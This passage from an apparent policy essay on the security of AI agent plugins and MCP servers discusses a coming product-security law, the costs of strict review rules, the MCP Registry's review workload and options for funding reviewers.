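From December 2027, commercial plugins will have to meet requirements that resemble several of the seven rules. Manufacturers will have to provide a contact point for vulnerability reports and handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Where technically feasible, they will also have to notify users when support ends, much as a label on an abandoned plugin would. If a product doesn't meet the security requirements, the manufacturer will have to correct, withdraw or recall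 it.

An update can also count as a *substantial modification*, after which the manufacturer has to assess the product again. One example in the act is a new input element that needs checks on what people enter. Adding an attachment argument to the email server might qualify. The publisher would then have to reassess the server, but the law wouldn't require the host to ask the user again.

A manufacturer also has to check the outside components it builds into a product, including free ones. A company that sells an agent with built-in tool servers will therefore have to examine those servers. The duty does not seem to cover plugins that users add later, which include most marketplace plugins, because the text describes components that the manufacturer integrates during design and development.

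The law would have done little in the six cases. The ClawHub attackers wouldn't have reported themselves, an individual offered postmark-mcp for free, and usually no one has a duty to watch for reclaimed usernames. The law will probably mainly affect companies that sell plugins or build them into products.

### What the rules would cost

**Strict rules may drive volunteers away.** Many plugins are small, free projects, and an author who wrote a tool in a weekend may delete it rather than promise to answer security reports. Nobody has measured how many would leave. Fewer would be lost if strict rules applied only to widely used plugins. Level 2 of Cable and Steindler's framework takes this approach to two-factor login, requiring it only for critical packages, such as the top 1% by downloads. In the MCP Registry, that would be about 216 of the 21,643 servers. The requirement would make popular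 servers harder to take over, but it would not cover new malicious plugins, which start with few downloads.

Reviewing every update before release can delay security fixes. If a review takes three days, users wait as long for a fix as they would under a three-day cooldown with no exemption. In the earlier example where attackers exploit flaws readily, such a wait tripled the number of harmful incidents. A registry could publish urgent fixes immediately and review them afterwards, but attackers could abuse this exemption, just as they could abuse an exemption from a cooldown. Limiting it to releases from the project's usual build system would reduce that risk.

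The host application has the most power to enforce the rules, and large companies make the main hosts. These companies could use security rules to exclude plugins that compete with their own products, or remove a popular plugin by mistake, as Google apparently did with GoFullPage. Letting users choose between several block lists would reduce this power, but some users would choose a bad list or none. A better compromise may be for hosts to enforce a short, shared list of confirmed malware, with published reasons and an independent appeals process, and let users judge quality themselves.

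Careful review of every release would need more people than the MCP Registry has. Its 72,606 versions appeared over about eleven months, or roughly 217 a day. Reviewing them would occupy nine or ten people full-time at 15 minutes each, or 38 people at an hour each. These estimates assume the average publication rate, although the registry is growing. The charter lists four members in the group that runs the registry, and they meet for half an hour a week.

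Automated scanning is much cheaper, but somebody still has to check its alarms. OpenSSF notes that nonprofit organisations run many package repositories and that security plans have to fit their resources. Each way of paying also has a drawback:

- Fees from publishers would drive away volunteers before they deterred criminals, who could treat the fee as a business expense.
- Subscriptions, as with private registries, protect only the companies that buy them.
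- Grants can pay for new features, but reviewers need a salary every month.
- Money from host companies is steadier, but gives those companies more influence.

Host companies are probably the best source of funding despite that influence, because plugins make their products more valuable and they already have to build the consent screens and block lists. They could pay into a fund managed by an independent organisation, so that no single company chooses the reviewers. The fund should first pay for checking updates to the most widely used plugins, where a harmful release that reviewers miss could affect the most people.
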